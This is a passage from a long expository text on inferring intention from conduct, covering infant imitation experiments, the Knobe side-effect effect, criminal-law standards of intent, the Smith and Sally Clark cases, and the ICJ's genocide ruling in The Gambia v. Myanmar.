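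Researchers also disagree about how much infants learn about action from acting themselves. In some studies, babies too young to grasp things practised picking up objects with "sticky mittens" and then expected other people to reach efficiently. In others, babies expected this without any practice. Liu and Almeida (2022) review these studies in *Knowing before doing* and describe the two findings as only seemingly contradictory.

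### Failed attempts

Older infants can show what they think someone was trying to do by doing it themselves. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months with five specially made toys, such as a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull and a box with a button that sounded a buzzer when pressed with a stick. Ten children watched an adult complete the action for each toy. Another ten watched him try and fail each time. For example, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down beside the button.

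Children who had seen the adult only fail performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, and children who had seen him succeed performed it in 38. The first group took only about a second longer on average, so they did not seem to find the act by experimenting with the toy. Children who had seen no demonstration performed it in 12 of 50 trials. A last group performed it in 10, after watching the adult handle the toys for just as long without appearing to attempt anything. For example, he passed the stick over the button without pressing it.

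Meltzoff tested whether a hand slipping off a dumbbell might just draw attention to the dumbbell's ends, in which case the children need not have understood any intention. He built a device with mechanical pincers that pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off much as the hand did. Sixty more children watched either the device or a person. They paid close attention to both, but 60% pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing the person fail, compared with 10% after seeing the machine fail, so the movement alone was not enough. However, no group saw the machine succeed, and children of this age may copy machines less whether or not the machines succeed.

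Meltzoff reported in passing that nine of the ten children who had watched the adult merely handling the toys copied at least one pointless movement, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. This finding deserves more attention than he gave it, because it shows that children of this age copied an adult's movements unless those movements suggested an attempt at something else.

Strictly speaking, the children who pulled the dumbbell apart were wrong about what the adult intended. Meltzoff points out in a footnote that the man was a confederate who intended only to look as if he was trying to pull it apart. The children couldn't have known this, because trying and pretending to try would produce the same movements. They drew the conclusion that most adults would have drawn, and Meltzoff was testing whether they would.

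### A lamp and a forehead

A person's choice of means can also be evidence of what she intends. In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds a woman who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants could see that her hands were free. For others, she pretended to be cold and used both hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands tried the lamp with their own foreheads, compared with only 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. (All of them used their hands as well.)

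The researchers argued that the infants were imitating rationally. If a woman uses her forehead when her hands are free, she has passed up an easier method, which suggests that using the forehead has some advantage. But if she is holding a blanket, she has no easier method, so an infant whose hands are free has no reason to copy her.

Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. They noticed that infants usually put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, and suggested that infants copy the action more readily when the woman's posture matches their own. In the team's experiments, infants copied her often when she rested each hand on a ball on the table, and less often when she held her hands in the air, although her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*,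 replied that these results have other possible explanations.

The blanket itself may have distracted the infants from what the woman did with her head, because a woman wrapped up to the neck is a strange sight. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, tested this on 58 infants by adding two conditions to the original pair. In one, the woman wrapped herself up at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball with the infant without using her hands. In the other, her hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table.

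| What the infant saw | Infants who used their foreheads | Rational imitation predicts | Distraction predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 | Many | Many |
| Hands holding a blanket | 4 of 14 | Few | Few |
| Hands holding a blanket, after five minutes to get used to it | 11 of 15 | Few | Many |
| Hands free, with smiley faces | 8 of 15 | Many | Few |

Suppose, roughly, that an infant copies with probability 10/14 when an account predicts "many" and 4/14 when it predicts "few". The result for the familiar blanket is then about 600 times more probable if the explanation is distraction than if it is rational imitation. That figure is too high, because each probability is estimated from just 14 infants. The result for the smiley faces favours rational imitation, but only by 2.5 to 1, and the faces may have been less distracting than the blanket. Overall, the evidence clearly favours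 distraction. It also counts against Paulus's explanation, because infants readily copied a woman whose hands were under a blanket and not on the table.

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 30 children in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care. Half of the first group and 42% of the second used their foreheads, and whether the adult's hands were visible made no significant difference. But only ten children in the laboratory study saw the adult's hands, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference there. They also left out any sign that the adult was cold, which may have made the blanket harder to understand.

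Several laboratories have found the original difference, and it is probably real, but the experiment is no longer good evidence that 14-month-olds weigh up other people's reasons.

### Unwilling or unable

A person who doesn't hand over food may be unwilling to, or may be trying and failing. For a hungry onlooker, it is worth waiting only if the person is trying. In 2004, Call, Hare and colleagues reported in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* that chimpanzees, without any training, produced more behaviours and left sooner when a human was unwilling to give them food than when the human was unable to.

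*Unwilling versus unable*, by Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, tested whether infants can tell when an adult won't give them a toy and when she can't. The adult either kept the toy on purpose, by teasing the child with it or playing with it herself, or failed to hand it over, for example because she dropped it. Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, reaching for the toy or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no sign of distinguishing the two.

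Results like these changed Tomasello and Call's view of apes. They had earlier concluded that chimpanzees predict what others will do from past experience, without understanding the goals behind it. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the newer experiments and decided that chimpanzees do understand goals and intentions, though not false beliefs. The sceptical explanation is hard to exclude completely, because teasing and fumbling look different, and a chimpanzee that has lived among keepers may have learned which movements usually come before food. To rule this out, experimenters would need forms of unwillingness and inability that the animal has never met, and even then it might respond as it does to the most similar movements it knows.

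### How well inverse planning predicts people's judgements

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether their models match how adults infer goals. In their first experiment, people watched an agent travel partway through a maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked places. They then compared the average ratings with the probabilities from each model. The model in which an agent can change its goal fit the ratings best, with a correlation above 0.95.

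Someone who looked only at the agent's latest step might give similar ratings. The second experiment therefore showed people more of the path and asked what the agent had been aiming for at an earlier point. People used the later steps to reinterpret the earlier ones, as the model predicted. The third experiment involved predicting an agent's next journey from its previous ones, and the version of the model that included subgoals did best. So people seem to choose an idea of what a goal is that suits the behaviour, rather than having one fixed idea.

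A high correlation means that people's ratings rose and fell with the model's, but it doesn't show that people perform anything like the same calculation. The researchers also chose the model's settings, such as how reliably the agent picks the best step, to fit the ratings. The experiment compared people's answers with the model's, not with the aims of any real traveller, so it doesn't show whether people are good at reading goals. The mazes were also easy to interpret in one respect, because the only possible goals were places that everyone could see.

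### When the movement is the goal

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, argued that observers take a person's movements themselves to be the goal, but only when the movements look intentional and are not an efficient way to achieve anything else. A dancer who slides left and then right, for example, ends up where she started, so her movements are an inefficient way to get anywhere. Many researchers had assumed that observers can't see a goal in such movements, and some had defined a goal as an effect on the outside world.

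Their first experiment used an animated character called Tim, who jumped, moved left and came back, jumped, moved right and came back, and then repeated the first part. For 26 of the 128 American adults who took part online, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, so that Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. All 26 said this was his intention. The other 102 saw identical movements in an empty space. About half (50 people) said Tim's intention was simply to move that way, for instance "to jump and roll around". About a third thought he wanted something they couldn't see, such as a view over an obstacle, and several said he was dancing, exercising or amusing himself. Only two said he had no intention.

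People's predictions matched their explanations. Tim's next move either continued the left-right pattern or broke it. In the version with balls, breaking the pattern put the last yellow ball in the yellow box. Of the people who thought he was moving for the sake of it, 84% expected the pattern to continue, compared with only 8% of those who had seen him sorting balls. Among people who had watched the empty scene but guessed at some outside goal, 58% did, which was no better than chance. People who had seen the same film therefore expected different moves, depending on what they thought Tim intended.

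In a second experiment with 62 people, Schachner and Carey tested whether people described the movements only because they couldn't think of anything better to say. They also asked what Tim was keeping secret, which nobody could know. Most people said that they didn't know or that he had no secret, and nobody answered that the movements were his secret. In one version of the experiment, Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path. None of the 30 people who saw this said that he intended the movements, and 27 said that he intended to sleep. When Tim was awake and moving by himself, 14 of 30 thought the movements were his goal.

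Another possible explanation was that people attend to movements when an action changes nothing. In the last experiment, 154 people saw Tim holding a star near a box with a star on it. He jumped towards the box, and in some versions he then jumped away from it, back towards it and so on. The table leaves out the four people who thought his actions were accidental.

| Tim's path | Does he end where he started? | People who said the movements were his goal |
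|---|---|---|
| Towards the box | No | 0 of 30 |
| Towards, away | Yes | 10 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards | No | 12 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards, away | Yes | 13 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | No | 10 of 30 |

The numbers jump once, as soon as Tim's path becomes a silly way to reach the box, and then stay about level. They should keep rising if people were responding to repetition, and the second and fourth rows should stand out if people were responding to the lack of change, but neither happens.

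Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. Any movement fits *some* goal of moving in exactly that way, so the general idea that Tim moves for the sake of moving predicts no particular movement. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tim makes six moves, each to the left or the right, which allows 64 different sequences. If he wants to reach a box on the right, he goes right every time with probability 0.9, and the other 63 sequences share the remaining 0.1 equally. If he is moving for its own sake, each of the 64 sequences has a probability of 1/64. If he goes right six times, the odds favour the box by about 58 to 1, even though "he wanted to move right six times" fits his moves perfectly. If he goes right twice, left twice and right twice, the odds favour movement for its own sake by about 10 to 1.

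This is a useful answer to a problem in the formal models. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, had to exclude an agent's own movements from its possible goals. People seem to include such goals but spread probability so thinly across them that they infer one only when the alternatives explain the behaviour poorly.

Observers therefore conclude that "she is doing it for its own sake" partly by ruling out the other aims they have thought of. A man who paces up and down a station platform may be trying to keep warm, but someone watching from a heated café who hasn't thought of the cold could reason well and still conclude that he likes pacing. We can't use Tim to find out how often people make this mistake, because he is a drawing and there is no fact about what he was trying to do.

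Schachner and Carey suggest that the same inference explains why children sometimes faithfully copy an adult's needless movements. In one study they describe, infants watched someone make a toy mouse hop across a table. The infants were much more likely to copy the hopping if the mouse ended at an empty spot than if it hopped into a little house there. The children who pushed inwards on Meltzoff's dumbbell may have been doing something similar.

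Movements that achieve nothing physical can have a social purpose too. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, infants saw a character either watch or copy two others, one that took efficient paths and one that did not. Infants expected the character to approach the efficient one afterwards if it had only watched, but the inefficient one if it had copied both. This makes sense if copying is evidence of a social bond, because anyone might take the short path, but there are few reasons to copy someone's pointless detour unless you want to be like them or with them. Infants also stop expecting efficiency when two agents work towards a shared goal, according to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*. An exaggerated movement may waste effort but help a partner see what is coming.

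### Intentions in moral dilemmas

Knowing someone's goal doesn't tell us which of the other results were means to it and which were side effects. Max Kleiman-Weiner, Tobias Gerstenberg, Sydney Levine and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) extended inverse planning to cover this. Their model observer uses a person's choice to infer how much he values each possible result. She also works out which results the choice depended on, by comparing what he did with what he would have done if things had been different. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's later definition of intention uses a similar comparison, but starts with the person's values already known.)

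Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues applied the model to trolley problems, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people to another. Suppose a man diverts it away from his brother and towards two strangers. If he valued all lives equally, he would have left the trolley alone, so his choice is strong evidence that he acted to save his brother. Now suppose four strangers are with the brother and only one person is on the other track. A man who cared about everyone equally would divert the trolley, and so would one who cared only about his brother, so an observer who sees him divert it learns little about which kind of man he is.

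The model accounted for people's judgements about what the agent intended in both classic and new trolley problems. It also accounted for their judgements of whether the action was permissible, which it predicted partly from the inferred intention. This supports the idea that ordinary observers use something like a counterfactual test. In this model, moral judgement comes after the inference about intention, but in a well-known experiment, people's moral judgements seem to influence what they infer about intention.

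### The chairman who didn't care

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers. Of the people who heard this story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

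Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman again didn't care, and the environment benefited. 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap when he told 42 people about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to the top of a hill, and doesn't care that this will move them into the line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. 77% said that he intentionally moved them into the line of fire, and 30% that he intentionally moved them out of it.

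Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test gives the same result for both chairmen. Each wants only the profit and would go ahead whether or not the environment was going to change anyway. An observer trying to work out the structure of their plans should therefore reach the same conclusion about both.

The result is one of the most reliable in this field. In a replication project called Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave the chairman's story to nearly 8,000 people. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that he acted intentionally was about 5.3 when the side effect was harmful and 2.2 when it was helpful. But Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) tested adults from eight very different cultures and found that the effect did not generalise well. In rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu, people were more likely to call the *good* side effect intentional. Follow-up experiments suggested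 that this reversal was not due to what the words meant, and that it may have had to do with the chairman's status.

### Why harm seems more intentional

Moral bias is an obvious explanation, but it doesn't fit all of Knobe's cases. On this explanation, people want to blame the chairman, and calling the harm intentional helps to justify the blame. Knobe's participants did give the harmful agents far more blame than they gave the helpful ones praise, with averages of 4.8 and 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. But in a case Knobe produced later, an executive in Nazi Germany changes his business to increase profits, knowing that the change will violate a law for identifying people by race. Most people said that he violated the law intentionally, although presumably few of them blamed him for it. When the change instead happened to fulfil the law's requirements, far fewer said that he fulfilled them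 intentionally. Knobe thinks moral considerations are part of how the concept of intentional action works, not a distortion of it.

Edouard Machery (2008) proposed that people call a side effect intentional when they see it as a cost that someone accepts in return for a benefit. In his example, which has no moral stakes, Joe orders the largest smoothie in the shop, hears that it now costs a dollar more, and says he doesn't care. Asked about this case, 95% of people said he paid the extra dollar intentionally. In another version, Joe hears instead that the smoothie comes in a special cup, and only 45% of people said he got the cup intentionally. The comparison isn't quite fair, because paying is how Joe gets his smoothie, so the extra dollar looks more like part of his means than a side effect.

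Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo (2010) argued that people may be reasoning well. A norm gives everybody a reason to comply, so complying reveals little about a person, but breaking the norm reveals that he had a stronger reason or didn't care. For example, a chairman who cares about the environment might approve a harmful programme with probability 0.1 and a helpful one with probability 0.95, while an indifferent chairman might approve either with probability 0.9. Approving the harmful programme would then multiply the odds that the chairman is indifferent by 9, while approving the helpful one would barely change them. In three experiments, Uttich and Lombrozo found that people's judgements followed norms in general, not only moral ones, which also makes sense of judgements about the Nazi executive.

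This is the most convincing account of why norms matter, but it is incomplete. Both chairmen have already said that they don't care about the environment, so if people believe them, they can learn little more from the decision. Perhaps people are used to learning more from broken norms and do the same here, even though they have already been told what the chairmen care about. In any case, evidence that a man is indifferent to a harm is not evidence that he needed it for his plan. It would be a mistake to conclude from the word "intentionally" that the damage was the chairman's means or his end, even if everybody in the park would have used that word.

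Ordinary speakers can avoid this mistake when they have better words to choose from. Hugh McCann found that far fewer people would say that the chairman *intended* to harm the environment than that he harmed it intentionally. Bratman drew the same distinction for Strategic Bomber. When Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle (2010) let people pick the most accurate of several descriptions, most chose to say that he harmed the environment knowingly, and very few that he harmed it intentionally. People who have to answer yes or no to "did he do it intentionally?" may say yes because a no would suggest that he didn't know what he was doing.

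## How courts infer intention from conduct

A psychologist can let people choose between "knowingly" and "intentionally", but jurors usually have to say yes or no to a charge, and somebody may go to prison for life as a result. Legislators and judges have therefore defined the states of mind that count as guilty and limited the shortcuts jurors may take in inferring them.

### Purpose and knowledge

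American criminal law mostly separates aiming at a result from expecting it. This distinction owes a lot to the model laws that the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962. Lehman and Phelps, in *Model Penal Code*, credit these laws with influencing a large majority of states to change their own.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person causes a result *purposely* if causing it is his "conscious object", and *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. Someone who consciously takes an unjustifiable risk acts *recklessly*, and someone who ought to have noticed the risk but didn't acts *negligently*.

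In these terms, Terror Bomber kills the children purposely and Strategic Bomber kills them knowingly. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives a peacetime example in which a campaigner against child labour blows up a factory. She would prefer not to hurt the night guard, but she is practically certain that he will die, so she kills him knowingly. Ashton's distant assassin kills purposely even though he is unlikely to hit his target.

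Under the Code, a prosecutor doesn't have to show whether the campaigner wanted the guard dead, because killing someone either purposely or knowingly is murder. The difference between purpose and knowledge matters more for people who help with crimes. A shopkeeper who sells a ladder to a man he knows is a burglar is an accomplice under the Code only if his purpose is to help with the burglary. To find out, we could look for the kind of evidence that Bratman's account suggests, such as whether the shopkeeper asked how high the windows were.

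### Virtual certainty

English judges spent nearly forty years deciding how much foresight the word "intention" covers in murder cases. A jury can convict a person of murder if he intended to kill or to cause really serious injury. In the 1970s the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the murder conviction of a woman named Hyam, who had set fire to the house of her rival in love and killed the children inside. The trial judge had told the jury that it was enough if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The three judges in the majority each gave a different account of what she had to have foreseen.

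The present rule comes from the House of Lords' decision in *R v. Woollin* (1998). A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if he must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. They held that where a defendant may not have wanted the result, jurors can find that he intended it only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that he knew it was.

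The judges thought a lower threshold would blur the line between intention and recklessness. Lord Steyn, who gave the main opinion, accepted that the rule might let some people escape a murder conviction. If a terrorist's bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, for example, the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. But he would still be guilty of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence.

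Lawyers disagree about whether this rule defines intention or only describes evidence for it. Lord Steyn wrote that a result foreseen as virtually certain *is* an intended result, and he changed the standard direction so that jurors "find" intention instead of "inferring" it. *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) concerned two men who threw a student into a river although he couldn't swim. The Court of Appeal treated the rule as one of evidence, though it saw little practical difference between the two readings.

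Foresight is rather poor evidence of purpose. Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both know that the children will die, so this knowledge does little to distinguish them (its likelihood ratio is about 1). It can only rule out a third pilot who had no idea that the school was there. If "intention" means purpose, a jury that has established virtual certainty is still far from establishing intention. The virtual-certainty rule makes more sense as a decision to punish purpose and near-certain knowledge in the same way, which is how Ashton's definitions for algorithms treat what he calls oblique intent. We should therefore be careful about treating an English murder verdict as a finding about the killer's purpose.

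### Presuming that people intend natural results

For a long time judges told juries that people intend the natural and probable results of their acts. This is a sensible rough generalisation, since people who light the gas under a kettle usually want hot water. But in *Director of Public Prosecutions v. Smith* (1961), the House of Lords turned it into something close to a rule of law. A driver trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car and killed him. The Lords held that the driver should be treated as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his place would have foreseen, whether or not he actually did.

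Parliament reversed this in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Under the section, a court or jury may infer that a person intended or foresaw a result of their actions, but does not have to do so merely because the result was natural and probable. It must decide from all the evidence, drawing whatever inferences seem proper.

The US Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but argued that, because of a personality disorder made worse by drink, he had not done so purposely or knowingly. The trial judge told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this instruction was unconstitutional. A juror might have thought the presumption settled the matter, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. But the state had to prove his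 state of mind beyond a reasonable doubt.

Suppose a woman pushes a friend into a deep pool and he drowns because he can't swim. A juror who presumes that people intend the natural results of their actions needs no further evidence to conclude that she meant to drown him. But the push is just as probable if she was playing about and thought he could swim. Evidence that he had told her he couldn't swim, or that she stood and watched him drown, would distinguish between these two explanations, but the presumption gives the juror no reason to ask for it.

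### Whether jurors can use the categories

All this assumes that jurors can tell the categories apart. Francis Shen and four colleagues tested that assumption in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011). They gave ordinary people short stories about a man who causes harm, and varied whether he did it purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault. In some experiments people decided how much to punish him, and in others they classified his state of mind.

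Even without the Code's definitions, people were good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct. They could not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct, even after reading the definitions. Confusing the two can greatly change the sentence for a killing. In Colorado, for example, someone who kills knowingly can ordinarily expect at least 16 years in prison, whereas someone who kills recklessly may get probation.

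The people in these experiments were told the man's state of mind. A real juror has to infer from conduct what a defendant expected, and then decide whether "practically certain" or "a substantial risk" describes it better, so real verdicts are probably less reliable. But hearing lawyers argue about the distinction and discussing it with other jurors may help. The experiments are more encouraging about purpose, since people seem to recognise an aim fairly easily when it is described to them.

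### Three deaths in the bath

The jury that tried George Joseph Smith in London in 1915 heard no description of his state of mind from anyone. Three women who had gone through a wedding ceremony with him had drowned in the bath: Bessie Mundy in 1912, Alice Burnham in 1913 and Margaret Lofty in 1914. Inquests had treated all three deaths as accidents or natural misfortunes. Burnham's father then read about Lofty's death in a newspaper, noticed the resemblance to his daughter's and alerted the police.

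Smith was charged with murdering all three women but was tried only for murdering Mundy. The judge still let the jury hear about the other two deaths. *Makin* (1894) was a case about a couple who took in babies for money and buried them in their gardens. English courts had accepted since then that a prosecutor may not use other deaths to argue that a defendant is the sort of man who kills, but may use them to answer a claim that the death was an accident. The American lawyer John Henry Wigmore illustrated the reasoning with a hunter whose companion's bullet whistles past his head. The hunter may put one such shot down to bad aim, but he won't still believe that after the third.

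Suppose, using invented figures, that before any deaths the odds that a husband plans to drown his wife are one to a million. If he plans it, he succeeds with probability 0.5. If he doesn't, she drowns in the bath by accident with probability one in 100,000. The likelihood ratio for each death is 50,000, and the middle column below shows how the odds change.

| Deaths | Odds of murder if accidents are independent | Odds of murder if a few innocent husbands bring a high risk |
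|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| One | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 |
| Two | 2,500 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Three | 125,000,000 to 1 | 250 to 1 |

After one death, an accident is still a much better explanation than murder, so the inquest into Mundy's death reached a reasonable conclusion. After two deaths, murder is much more likely, and after three it is overwhelmingly likely.

The middle column assumes that if Smith is innocent, one wife's accident makes the next no more likely. Suppose instead that one innocent husband in 2,000 has wives at unusual risk of drowning, perhaps because he is drawn to women who have fits or keeps giving his wives a strong sleeping draught before a hot bath. Each of his wives drowns with probability one in 100, while for other innocent husbands the risk is about one in 200,000. The average risk of a first accident is still one in 100,000, so the first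 death has the same effect on the odds as before. But an innocent husband who has lost one wife is now quite likely to be one of the high-risk husbands, so later deaths are less surprising. (The loose bulb likewise made repeated flicks of the light on successive nights less surprising.) Three deaths now give odds of 250 to 1, which is still strong evidence but 500,000 times weaker than before.

Other facts made a shared innocent cause hard to believe in Smith's case. The women were unrelated and died in three different towns, so any such cause must have travelled with him. He had also prepared for the deaths in ways that an innocent husband would have had no reason to. Mundy made a will in his favour a few days before she drowned, and he had taken her to a doctor, claiming that she had fits. Burnham and Lofty had both insured their lives.

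These preparations are also evidence of Smith's motive. Repetition is good evidence that he drowned the women on purpose, but he could have drowned as many out of hatred. Smith had married several other women bigamously and simply made off with their savings. Mundy's money was in a trust, and he couldn't get at the capital while she was alive. He seems to have killed only when a death would bring him money, which is what we would expect if the deaths were a means to the money.

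### One in 73 million

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart. Roy Meadow, a well-known paediatrician, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths, meaning sudden deaths that doctors can't explain, in a family like Clark's was about 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring a published estimate that a baby in a family with a wage earner, no smokers and a mother over 26 had a 1 in 8,543 chance of dying this way.

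Squaring is correct only if a first cot death has no bearing on the risk of a second. But brothers share genes, parents and a bedroom, so whatever killed one may well threaten the other. If the risk to a baby whose brother had already died were, say, one in 100 (an invented figure), the probability of two deaths would be about 1 in 850,000, or 85 times the probability the jury heard.

Even a correct figure would have given only the probability that a family loses two babies to cot death, which a juror could easily mistake for the probability that Clark was innocent. To work out the probability of innocence, the juror also needs to know how likely double murder was, and very few mothers murder two babies. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that single cot deaths outnumber infant murders by about 17 to 1, and double cot deaths outnumber double murders by about 9 to 1. If we know only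 that two babies have died and that the cause was either double cot death or double murder, the second ratio puts the probability of murder at about 10%.

Hill's figures also show that a second death is evidence of murder. It roughly doubles the odds, from 1:17 to 1:9, which is a probability of 10%. Meadow's method would have made that evidence seem thousands of times stronger. The jury also heard medical evidence, which could have moved the probability in either direction. In 2003, when Clark had been in prison for more than three years, the Court of Appeal quashed her convictions after her supporters learned that a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that the younger boy might have died of an infection.

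A juror in Smith's trial who reasoned only that three drownings were too many for chance would have made the same mistakes as Meadow and reached the right verdict by luck. Men who drown their wives for money are also very rare. Convicting Smith was justified because innocent explanations predicted the evidence, including what he did before each death, much worse than guilt did. The prosecution had no evidence against Clark comparable to the will or the rehearsed story about fits in Smith's case.

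### A pattern with one reasonable explanation

International judges face the same problem on a much larger scale when one state accuses another of genocide. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, killing members of a group is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part. Governments seldom announce that intention, so judges usually have to infer it from what soldiers and officials did.

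In 2007, in a case that Bosnia brought against Serbia, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, held that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else. It required evidence that was "fully conclusive". In 2015, deciding claims that Croatia and Serbia had made against each other, it explained that this intent must be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". According to Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, the exception is when a general plan has been convincingly demonstrated.

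Few accusations have met this standard. In the Bosnian case, the court found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered some 8,000 mostly Muslim men and boys in 1995. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish that genocide, but not for committing it. In a 2015 judgment, the court found no genocide at all (Amos, *The Court Finally Said the Word*, 2026). Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argues that the court's approach to evidence is bound to make findings of genocide rare.

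Martin points out that people arguing about the standard often confuse three questions: how sure the judges must be, what rule should govern an inference from conduct, and whether genocidal intent requires purpose or only knowledge. The third question raises the *Model Penal Code*'s distinction again. An official who drives a group out of its homes to get the land, knowing that many will die on the road, resembles Strategic Bomber. Making intent easier to prove would not settle whether his knowledge is enough.

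The meaning of "destroy" is also disputed. The court has held that the intended destruction must be physical or biological. Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026) cites a growing number of scholars who think that intent to destroy a group in other senses should count too. If permanently breaking up a community could count as destroying it, many expulsions would become evidence of genocide instead of a rival explanation.

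### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In August 2017, after a Rohingya armed group attacked police and army posts, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State, where most of the country's Rohingya Muslims lived. The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar in 2019. *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, from the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, describes how The Gambia asked the court to infer intent from the pattern of the attacks, using indicators from the 2015 judgment: their scale, nature and gravity, and the targeting of one group. Myanmar replied that the operations were legitimate counter-terrorism.

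On 19 November 2026, the court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against a state. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, lists the main findings of fact. The court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 people killed. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and about 392 villages were partly or wholly in ruins.

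The contents of the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) show how the judges organised the inference. They first considered the general context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech and earlier military operations. They then considered the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, followed by sexual violence and the targeting of children, and how systematic and extensive the attacks were. After that, they asked whether other inferences could explain what Myanmar had done.

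Some of this evidence bears on one rival explanation and some on another. The court found that soldiers had systematically shot at people fleeing their villages. Green, in *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, argues that neither counter-terrorism nor a policy of expulsion would explain such killings. This is a strong point because someone who only wants people gone has no reason to shoot them as they leave, except perhaps to make the others go faster. He says the same about Myanmar's replacement of Rohingya villages with security bases and settlements for other groups, but this is less convincing because a government that wanted only to expel the Rohingya would also want to leave them nothing to come back to.

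Similarly, the number of villages attacked is evidence of a common policy, but it may not reveal the policy's purpose, which the judges had to decide. If soldiers do the same thing in hundreds of places, we can dismiss the idea that a few undisciplined units were to blame, much as we can dismiss the idea of an accident after three drownings. But suppose that burning a village is equally probable whether commanders mean to expel its people or to destroy them. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for each village and remains 1 for all 392 together.

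The six dissenting judges did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic reports in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that they thought the evidence would not meet the only-reasonable-inference test even if all of it were proven. The main disagreement was therefore about what the facts showed about intention. The dissenters also accused the majority of keeping the old standard in name while applying it more flexibly, and Milanovic agrees that the court's approach to fact-finding has become more flexible. Cohen and Shany complain in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that it is now hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and other crimes against humanity.

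According to Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, the two sides agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but that other intents can exist alongside it. An army can mean to drive out part of a group and destroy another part, or destroy some people in order to terrify the rest into leaving. Evidence that Myanmar wanted the Rohingya gone therefore does not by itself count against genocide. The competing explanation is that Myanmar wanted them gone and did not intend to destroy any substantial part of the group. Klamberg wants courts to have a method for checking whether the evidence supports each alternative and whether that alternative excludes genocidal intent.

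The ruling is final and binding, but the court cannot enforce it and can only report non-compliance to the UN Security Council (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026). Myanmar must investigate and punish those responsible and let displaced Rohingya return safely. It has two years to report on the restitution it has made and the compensation it proposes. Its government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026). The judges' disagreement about inference will matter again in South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza, which is years from completion.

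### Standards of proof as probabilities

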